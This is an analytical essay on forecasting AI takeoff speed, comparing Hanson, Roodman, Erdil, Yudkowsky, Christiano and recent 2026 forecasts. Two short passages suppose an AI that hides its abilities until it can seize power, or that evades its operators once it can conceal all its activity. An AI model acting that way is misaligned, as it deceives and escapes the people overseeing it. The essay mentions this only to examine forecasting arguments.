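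But a baseline of 6.3 years is inconsistent with a speedup of 60. If industry doubles every 6.3 years, it grows about 144 times as fast as farming, and the past speedups range from about 140 to 250. Hanson's paper accordingly gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the other fit gives three weeks to three months. The published "week to a month" seems to mix the two fits.

Growth since then favours the slower forecast. When modes are combined this way, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with equal weights when the modes are the same size. Hanson's preferred fit therefore implies that the world economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts the most recent doubling at 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

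Even the slower forecast, Hanson's, is gradual only compared with a takeover within days. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sums up his expectation as "a gradual affair", like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But Hanson calculated in 2008 that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. A million-fold increase is 20 doublings, which would take 300 years at the old rate. The economy would not jump from one day to the next, but governments would have about five years to adapt.

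### Dating the transition

Hanson estimated when the next transition would come by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. The foraging economy doubled about nine times before farming took over, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry took over. The industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, so by those precedents the next transition was overdue. If the industrial economy instead doubled 16 times, as animal brain size had, it would have six doublings left, and on that basis Hanson expected the transition by around 2075.

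This date also seems to rest on the 6.3-year fit, for which the paper gives 2072. Six more doublings at a steady 15 years would end in about 2098. The choice of precedent matters even more. The dates in Hanson's paper range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the fit, the precedent and exactly what he counted, and three of them had passed before he published. It is also hard to see why the number of times the largest brains doubled in size should predict how often an industrial economy will double. Hanson wrote that any such regularity would have to hold for some unknown reason.

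Hanson's earlier attempts show how much the method's results can vary. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected that within about 50 years the economy would shift to a doubling time of between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), written the same month, he extrapolated the share of the world's capital that people invest and got a date of roughly 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that this trend had only three usable data points, and Hanson did not dispute it.

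### Machines as workers

In that 1998 essay, Hanson doubted that any single technology could quickly switch the world to very fast growth. Most products need many inputs, so making one of them much cheaper soon leaves the others as bottlenecks. For example, free electricity would change little in the short run, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery. To speed up everything, a technology would have to improve even the worst investment that people still think is worth making.

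By 2008, Robin Hanson had proposed machines that could replace human labour as a possible cause of the next jump in economic growth. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and nearly every kind of production needs human time and attention, so such machines would affect the whole economy at once. Radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing capital cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output.

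He thought the most likely way to get such a machine within a century was *whole brain emulation*. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record the type and position of every part of every neuron, then run a computer model of how those parts turn incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the model were good enough, the program would respond as the original brain does. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

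Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing an explosion. Hanson responds by comparing tasks to a landscape, where the tasks people do best are high ground, the tasks machines do best are under water, and the water rises as machines improve. So far, flooding one task has usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. But if a large part of the landscape is a flat plateau, a small further rise floods nearly all of that plateau. Emulations would create such a plateau, because their strengths and weaknesses would be almost the same as those of the people they replace.

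Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can make machine workers far faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, which Hanson thought could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, which has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. And a faster-growing economy would put more people and money into improving computers, which would make computing costs fall even faster.

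Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year after expenses, and its owner spends all of that on more machines. The number of machines then grows by 50% a year. If the price halves and earnings stay the same, the number grows by 100% a year. Higher profits can't increase the number of human workers this quickly, because people take about twenty years to raise and train.

On this argument, the economy could grow explosively without an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because the machines don't need to get smarter. An emulated engineer who never has a better idea than the original still adds to output, and the owner can afford more copies each year. Hanson concluded that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans seemed sufficient for very rapid growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* similarly reports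 that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

The plateau is the part of the argument most specific to emulation. An AI that is very good at some tasks and useless at others would take over work unevenly, and the tasks it still couldn't do could hold back the rest for a long time. Hanson's later forecasts rely on this slow replacement. According to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he now says that human-level AI could take a hundred years, because he extrapolates from how quickly AI has taken over human jobs. On the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu disagreed with that kind of extrapolation because AI has automated so little of the economy that the trend would imply centuries. They preferred to ask how many core abilities AI systems still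 lack.

### What can so few transitions show?

There have been only two transitions between modes of economic growth, the start of farming and the start of industry. The appearance of humans is a third if growth in brain size counts as the earlier mode. Hanson can say from this small sample that growth has sped up by a factor of around a hundred more than once, but the sample is weak evidence for an upper or lower limit on that factor.

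The foraging figures are also very uncertain. Hanson's series contains just two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, which he took from genetic and anthropological work. The foraging era may have begun only about 200,000 years ago, in which case the same 8.6 doublings took a tenth of the time. Growth under farming would then have been about 25 times as fast as under foraging, instead of 250, and a 25-fold speedup would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about seven months.

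The method can be tested on the past. A forecaster in 1700 who had Hanson's simpler fit, but knew only the foraging and farming modes, would have expected farming to last as many doublings as foraging had, and the next speedup to be as large as the last. On that forecast, a new mode would start around AD 2800, with output doubling about every three years. The industrial revolution came roughly a thousand years earlier, and the doubling time settled at 15 years. The forecaster would have been right that a dramatic speedup was possible but badly wrong about the date. Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum of exponentials then implied a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the true figure of 37. His preferred fit implied only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the industrial transition about forty years too late. He concluded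 that estimates of timing seem less reliable than estimates of growth rates, and both tests support this.

Whether the industrial revolution was a sudden switch is also disputed. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* tests for suddenness by checking whether output ever doubled in some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases it lists fall between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. The industrial revolution does not meet this test, which agrees with the slow transition in Hanson's preferred fit. If it is a better guide to the next speedup than the earlier cases are, growth should speed up mildly before it speeds up sharply.

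Productivity data weaken the assumption that an economy naturally grows with a constant doubling time between transitions. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by steady amounts and not by steady percentages. This doesn't refute Hanson's modes, because world output can still grow exponentially if people and machines multiply.

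The prediction also depends on which transitions are counted. Hanson included animal brains, and in the 2008 article he added, as a speculation, the growth of the universe before them. Someone else might add sex, writing or the first cells, and get different intervals and speedups. The farming and industry transitions are visible in output data, which is a reason to trust those rows of the table. But Hanson's date of 2075 comes from the brain row, and brain size isn't output.

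### "The wrong graph"

Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the quality of the data. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, he argued that Hanson's graph of world output against time is the wrong one to extend past the arrival of self-improving AI. He wanted to plot output against the amount of optimisation that went into producing it.

Suppose that every 100 units of research double an economy's output. If research suddenly rises from one unit a year to ten, the doubling time falls from a century to a decade. A historian looking at a graph of output over time might well call this a new growth mode, but the relationship between research and output hasn't changed. The graph also doesn't show what would happen with a million units a year, so Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people should be limited to a doubling time of one month.

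Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the causes behind Hanson's pattern of growth transitions would change once machines did the thinking, as he did with Moore's Law. In *The Weak Inside View* (November 2008), he added that house prices had risen for years and then fallen, even without a deep change in what drives them. He wanted to know why the transitions had happened, why they resembled one another, and whether the same causes were still at work.

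One reader replied that engineers relied heavily on computers to design chips, and that each generation needed more of this help to keep pace with Moore's Law. If problems get harder as quickly as designers get better, the time graph may stay straight. The reader added that people who had planned on progress faster or slower than Moore's Law had usually done badly, while those who simply followed the graph had done well. Hanson estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

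Yudkowsky is right that the graph of growth over time doesn't show what causes the growth. But the graph he prefers needs a unit for optimisation, and in 2008 he had none. His objection removes the upper limit from Hanson's forecast without replacing it with another number. The objection is also weaker against the emulation argument, where Hanson does say what would cause the speedup.

### One accelerating curve

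Roodman interprets the same history without separate modes. He fitted a single curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. The larger the economy, the faster it grows on average, so p is above 0 and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. His median estimate for that date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

Unlike Hanson's modes, this curve has a causal explanation that most economists would recognise. In Robert Solow's growth models, technology improves at a fixed rate that the economy can't influence, and growth is steady. Roodman lets the economy invest in technology as it does in everything else. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology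 doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then add four units of each input, which takes them from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. If the pattern continues, output next reaches 1,764.

On his fitted curve, output rises about 61-fold each time the years left before the singularity shrink by a factor of ten. That corresponds to a p of about 0.56, so each doubling of output takes roughly a third of the time remaining. The relationship between growth and size in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts p between 0.5 and 0.75.

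Hanson had tried a curve of this kind and rejected it. His best version went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for the exponential modes. But his modes have many more adjustable numbers, so they ought to fit better. Roodman's own checks are more informative. When he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated later output, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90%. The figures since 1990 have all been low compared with the simulations. So growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier pattern predicted, as Hanson's modes would suggest, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than a single accelerating curve implies.

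Such curves have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and jokingly concluded that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman doesn't take the infinity in his own projection literally either. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion.

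Erdil keeps Hanson's separate phases but is much less confident about when they end. He treats the number of doublings in a phase as random, with an unknown average, and learns about that average from the two completed phases, which lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings. He also takes into account that industry has already lasted about ten. The chance that the industrial phase lasts at least x more doublings then works out as

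(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

where 26.4 is the sum of the three numbers. This gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 40 years at the recent pace, and a median of about 11 doublings. If he allows for occasional very long phases, the chance within two doublings drops to about 5%. These figures come from history alone. To make a transition within two doublings as likely as not, evidence about AI would have to be about six times as probable in a world where one is that close as in a world where it isn't. Erdil did not think the evidence he had came anywhere near that, although he gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition came within a century or so.

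| | Growth before the change | When | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Steady | Overdue, or around 2075 | Doubles every week to a month |
| Roodman | Already accelerating | 2031 to 2063 | Doubling times keep shrinking until some limit intervenes |
| Erdil | Steady | 14% chance within about 40 years | At least three times as fast, with no precise figure |

These dates refer to different events, so they can't be averaged. Ordinary growth figures also mean different things under the three models. On Roodman's curve, output should have been doubling in about nine years by 2019, so every further decade of steady growth counts against the curve. Erdil thinks growth stays steady before a transition, with signs appearing less than half a doubling time in advance, which would be under ten years at today's pace.

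## What must a forecast of the date and speed state?

In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, his reply to Yudkowsky's June 2008 post, Hanson remarked that their forecasts did not yet obviously conflict. His was unconditional and concerned the next big innovation, whatever it turned out to be, while Yudkowsky was writing about full machine intelligence. Hanson pointed out that neither of them had claimed full machine intelligence would come next, and that Yudkowsky had not argued for a date that clashed with his.

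Two forecasts conflict only if some course of events would count in favour of one and against the other. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts could both have been right. Suppose the first brain emulations start work in 2075, the year Hanson estimated, and the world economy begins to double every month. Some years later an engineer builds an AI that redesigns itself and within a week far surpasses every emulation. Hanson would have been right about the next innovation and Yudkowsky about self-improving machines. They could also both have been wrong, if the economy kept growing at 3% a year for two centuries and the first human-level AI then took decades to improve its own design.

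### What a testable claim needs

Comparing the two forecasts of 2008 part by part gives a list of what a forecaster has to specify:

1. The events that start and end the change. To expect superintelligence two weeks after the first AI that can write a useful program is very bold. To expect it two weeks after the first AI that outdoes every human researcher is much less so.
2. The quantity measured. Hanson used world output. Yudkowsky had optimisation in mind, and he had no unit for it.
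3. The earlier trend. If some ability doubled every year for a decade and then every six months, a doubling in three months is a fourfold speedup on the long trend but only a twofold one on the recent trend.
4. The size of the change and how long it lasts. A week at four times the usual pace puts AI three weeks ahead, and five years at that pace puts it fifteen years ahead.
5. The conditions. Hanson's forecast had none, so it already allowed for wars, laws and unforeseen inventions. If a forecaster assumes that nobody slows AI down, and then governments do, the forecast turns out neither right nor wrong.
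6. The inputs held fixed. A firm that doubles its pace of progress while it quadruples its stock of computers may have no feedback loop at all.
7. Whether the claim concerns one project or the whole world. Hanson complained in the same reply that Yudkowsky had so far said nothing about how unequal the transition would be.

Yudkowsky supplied some of these missing details in November. Hanson's odds for a sudden local takeoff then showed that the two really disagreed, but they would have had to define "sudden" numerically before they could bet on it.

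It can still be unclear which event starts the clock. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines. They include the creation of a system with a particular ability, the point at which AI has taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death.

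"AI takes over AI research" can refer to the date when machines could do the work or the date when they actually do it. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Firms might still employ people to do the research for years afterwards because of regulation or slow adoption. The same takeoff would then appear much longer if measured from the first date than from the second.

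A forecast must also state which ability it measures. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" ability at AI research tasks from "broad" ability at economically valuable work. AI systems might rapidly get better at raising their successors' benchmark scores while remaining about as useful to a hospital as before. A forecast of an explosion in "AI ability" would then be right on the narrow measure and wrong on the broad one.

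### How people have defined takeoff speed

*Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2014) classifies takeoffs, the transitions from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. These categories roughly match what people could do in the time available. Governments could hold inquiries and negotiate treaties over decades, but within a few days they could only carry out plans they had already made.

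The main weakness of Bostrom's definition is its unclear starting point. A system that outdoes most mathematicians but can't run a shop has no single level of ability, so two people could agree on everything it can do and still date the start of the takeoff five years apart. The categories are also wide, since nine months and nine years both count as moderate. And they leave out the date, the earlier trend and the inputs, so a takeoff could count as fast just because somebody connected ten times as many computers.

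Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who succeeded Hanson as the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, avoided the problem of levels by measuring world output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts applied this test to the distant past.

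Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years, by 84% in the fourth year and by 100% in the fifth. Output doubles over the first four years, since 1.03³ × 1.84 is about 2, and only then doubles in a single year. The test therefore counts this as a slow takeoff, even though annual growth jumped from 3% to 84% from one year to the next. The test also doesn't specify a date, and it gives no result if output never doubles within a year.

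Yudkowsky objected that economic output is a poor measure of AI progress. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road long after the cars worked, and an AI that meant to seize power might hide its abilities until it was ready. In either case, output would stay flat while ability rose, and might then leap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the underlying rate of progress never changed. If output ever doubles in one year without first doubling over four years, the economic effects will have come suddenly, but the AI behind them may have improved steadily.

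Tom Davidson, who built an early formal model of AI takeoff in 2023, measured takeoff speed by the time between AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them, with tasks weighted by economic value. This measure suits systems with uneven abilities, and it tracks what machines could do instead of what employers let them do. But nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks and their values. The interval also ends when machines match people at every cognitive task, which is about when Good's explosion would begin. And in Davidson's model, spending on computers and research can rise during the interval, so a short takeoff may be due in good part to that spending.

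The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a later interval in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which fitted the whole period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence into 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would take about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would reduce the pace further before any help from automated research. The forecast of speed therefore rests partly on forecasts of hiring and computer purchases, and someone who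 disagrees with the conclusion may disagree only about those.

### Nine months at four times the pace

Suppose that AI ability rises steadily for years on some agreed index, then rises four times as fast for nine months, and then returns to the old pace. AI has made three years' worth of progress in those nine months, so it is 2.25 years ahead of the trend. Whether this was a fast takeoff, or a takeoff at all, depends on the definition.

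By Bostrom's definition, a nine-month rise in AI ability is a moderate takeoff if AI starts at the human level and ends far beyond it. His categories don't describe a rise that starts below the human level or stops just above it.

Davidson's measure requires knowing how progress on the index translates into tasks. Suppose a year of ordinary progress lets AI perform another 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI could perform 40% when the fast period began. Over the next nine months, AI makes three years' worth of progress and goes from 40% to 100%. But it had passed 20% a year before the fast period began, so Davidson's takeoff lasted 21 months, 12 of them at the ordinary pace.

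Christiano's test gives no result yet. At 3% a year, world output grows by about 2.2% in nine months, and businesses may take years to make full use of the new systems.

Whether there was a discontinuity depends on whether progress is measured inside the laboratory or from public releases. Inside the laboratory, each month brought four months' progress, with no jump on any particular day. If the firm released nothing until the end of the nine months, the public would have seen three years' progress arrive at once, 2.25 years more than the trend had led them to expect. A firm could easily withhold its systems in this way. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities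 for internal use.

The outcome of a bet on a threefold speedup would depend on the averaging period. Suppose AI progresses at four times its usual rate for nine months and at its usual rate otherwise. Over a year that includes those nine months, AI makes 3.25 years of progress, so the bet wins. Over two years, it makes 4.25 years of progress, a little over twice the usual amount, so the bet loses.

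None of this was self-sustaining acceleration, because the pace rose once, stayed level and then fell. The firm might have rented more computers, or AI systems might have given its researchers a large boost that failed to build on itself. Suppose instead that the pace climbed steadily from the ordinary rate to seven times that rate, with staff and hardware held fixed. The average would still be four times the ordinary rate, so three years' progress would still arrive in nine months. But at the end of the ninth month AI would be improving seven times as fast as before and still speeding up. A forecast that gives only the size and duration of the change would fit both histories, although they would be very different in the tenth month.

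### Which dated forecasts disagree?

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave results from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Six days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) released *Paul Christiano*, an interview in which Christiano gave his own estimate.

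| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | AI on sale that outdoes 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, with 25% by 2039 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Panel's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | The same |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
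| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow |

The panel's event also requires that the AI beat the professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, that it cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and that most of the panel agree that such a system exists. The 2050 date assumes that the event happens this century. Experts gave a 20% chance that it will not, so they put the chance by 2050 below even. Multiplying the panel's medians, which is only an approximation, gives a 20% chance by 2039 and an even chance around 2057.

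The AI Futures Project and the panel forecast different things, but they still disagree. An AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would easily meet the panel's standard of ability, so the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance before 2028 to something harder than what the panel gives a 20% chance by 2039. The other differences between the forecasts could reconcile them only if there were at least a 43% chance that a deliberate slowdown, secrecy or high running costs would keep such systems from meeting the panel's definition until after 2039. (With a 57% chance of no such obstacle, the AI Futures Project's lowest figure gives 0.57 × 35%, or 20%.) The obstacle would have to be even more likely than that, because the panel's 20% must also cover the eleven years after 2028.

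Part of the gap arises because the forecasts were made at different times. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast mainly because of an outside assessment of progress at Anthropic that appeared in November. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029 less than three months earlier.

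The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. It forecast the length of the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI has done especially well at software, though, so this error is weaker evidence about other occupations.

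The remaining dates are closer together. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project thought it likely, but their estimates may differ by only a few percentage points. Christiano, who is associated with slow takeoff, nearly agrees with the AI Futures Project. He gave a one-in-three chance, just below the bottom of its range, for a similar event and a period about six weeks shorter. This need not contradict his old test, which concerned the order of doublings in world output, but superintelligence by late 2027 would leave little time for a four-year doubling to come first.

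None of the rows in the table gives a speed, and an early date doesn't imply an explosion. One of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues used linearly extrapolates the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue. In that model, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027 even if automation doesn't speed up progress any further. Someone who doesn't expect a superhuman researcher until 2060 could still think that the explosion will be over in a week.

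There is less survey evidence on speed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported a pilot study that asked whether growth in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The usual measure of better software, how well a model predicts text, misses improvements made after the main round of training, so the study used a hypothetical panel of judges who would compare the economic value of AI models. But METR saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently, which may explain part of the gap between 20% and 8%.

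In interviews in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about an intelligence explosion by name. They defined it as AI developing more advanced AI, which does the same "faster and better than the last time", leading to exponential growth and eventually a process that no longer needs people. This definition describes a feedback loop but includes no size, date, measure or fixed inputs. It also mixes exponential growth with a faster kind, because growth is faster than exponential if each round is quicker than the last by the same factor.

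In an interview study, researchers at the leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Most participants described a similar path from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers, but their predictions diverged after that point. They may therefore disagree about whether feedback will be strong enough, how soon it will start, or only what counts as an explosion. The sample can't show which, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and recruiters looked for people who had written papers on self-improvement or been recommended by earlier participants.

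The clearest disagreement about speed is between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) brought them together in late November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil described a software-only explosion, in which better AI uses a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of outside data so much more efficiently that about ten years of progress arrives in six months. That is twenty times the usual pace, compared with four times in the nine-month example. He thought it 10–20% likely within three years and said that Kokotajlo thought it over 50% likely. Kokotajlo broadly accepted this description of his view, but added the condition that companies don't substantially slow down.

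In their disagreement, Kokotajlo and Erdil specify most of the list, including the inputs, size, duration and period, but not how to measure "ten years of progress" or whether one company would make it alone. Kokotajlo's forecast has two parts. He thought that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would more likely than not follow. Both chances must be fairly high over the three years, for example 80% and 65%, for the overall chance to exceed 50%. Erdil mainly doubts the second part, the strength of the feedback, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even his figure is high compared with the 5–14% chance of a new growth mode within about forty years that he had estimated from economic history alone, although that estimate was about world output.

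A single outcome would not settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion within three years at 50% and Erdil puts it at 20%, three years without one would favour Erdil by only 1.6 to 1, while an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development during those years, the absence of an explosion won't count against Kokotajlo.

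## Would weaker versions come first and spread out the change?

Ten years of progress in six months would be less of a shock if the world had already lived with slightly weaker AI for years. Paul Christiano expects those years to come first, and argued for this in his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky answered the post passage by passage in September 2021. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains his comments and the conversation that followed.

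Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military abilities almost as great. If both are true, the world will already be changing quickly when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives, and annual growth will pass through 30% on its way from 3% to 3,000%.

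The argument relies heavily on investors' incentives. Suppose some sum of money would train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano reasons that half that sum, spent six months earlier, would almost certainly have bought an AI that could radically transform the world, earning its owner absurd profits for six months. For a sudden jump to happen, everyone with money would have to miss that opportunity.

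Similarly, he says AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. Take the earlier example of machines that do research a thousand times faster than people. Once they do 99.9% of the work, research already goes 500 times as fast, so automating the last 0.1% only doubles the pace. The total speedup is enormous, but if the last few per cent take years to automate, people can see most of it as it happens.

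A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense is still very fast by historical standards. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Just below and just above the threshold

Yudkowsky grants that weaker versions nearly always come first, in some sense, but denies that they have to matter. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical and no use as a source of power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

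A small gain in ability can also change what an AI has reason to do. If an AI could conceal 95% of its activity, its operators would probably still catch it, so it would do better to hold back. An AI that could conceal everything would not have that reason to hold back.

On self-improvement, Yudkowsky objected that even simple models of feedback don't behave as Christiano assumes, because neutron multiplication factors (k) of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different results. Suppose a pile starts with a million neutrons, and each generation is k times the size of the one before.

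| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 | 905,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 45 | 22 billion |

The first pile produces a billion neutrons in total, counting the original million, and then the reaction stops. In the second, the total grows without limit until something lowers k. This difference in outcome comes from a 0.2% change in the design.

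It makes very little difference at the start, though. After 100 generations an observer would struggle to tell that anything dramatic was happening. How long the growth takes to become dramatic depends on the length of a generation. In Fermi's pile a generation took about a tenth of a second on average, so a factor of 1.001 would double the count in a little over a minute. If one round of AI improvement takes a month, the same factor doubles the number of improvements per round in about 58 years. An explosion therefore requires the factor to climb well above one, not just cross the threshold, or the rounds to become very short.

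There may be warning below the threshold too. Human researchers supply a steady stream of improvements, whatever the machines do. If each improvement leads to k more, total progress eventually runs at 1/(1 − k) times the human rate. If k starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year, progress runs at roughly 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times the human rate before k reaches one in the fifth year. This is Christiano's world of mediocre self-improvers. But if a single new design takes k from 0.5 to 1.5, progress skips these intermediate rates. Both men could accept the equation, but they disagree about how quickly k would rise.

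*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also doubts that the reactor is a good model, because neutrons disappear whereas an improvement to a program stays. It gives the example of an immortal Elon Musk who can edit his own brain. He would probably become superintelligent eventually, but his first breakthrough might take years. Being able to edit his brain doesn't determine whether the next would take longer, because he had already found the easy one, or less time, because he was now slightly cleverer.

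Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would take a month, or possibly an hour, to go from mediocre to great at improving itself. He based this on humans, who took roughly 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, a very short time by evolution's standards. The comparison is loose because most of that human progress came from culture, and 10,000 years is a very long time by culture's standards.

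### Chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but have had less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI is similar, one of several seemingly equal increases in scale might matter far more than the rest.

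Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have gone unmade for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has never opened a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the management had neglected something obvious. AI companies try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so they should make easy improvements as soon as these become available.

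Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about possible minds. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small genetic change turned an ape into something that could eventually build a nuclear reactor. So some designs give a mind access to a vast range of subjects at once, and AI developers might run into one. He complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, found a reason the one known case of general intelligence might not apply, and then went back to the default.

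Christiano's reply weakens the example by removing a reason to expect a jump, but it gives little reason to expect smooth progress. The comparison also overstates the role of brains, since culture accounts for a good deal of the difference. People with modern brains lived as foragers for most of the species' history, and a forager's impact is much closer to a chimpanzee's than an astronaut's is. That history may not favour a gradual takeoff, because an AI that crossed the same threshold could read what humans took millennia to write.

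### How often does technology jump?

Single examples may never settle the argument, since Yudkowsky can always cite the atomic bomb and Christiano can always cite chess programs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count cases of sudden progress. The researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then chose measures for which they could find historical data. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the firing rate of guns.

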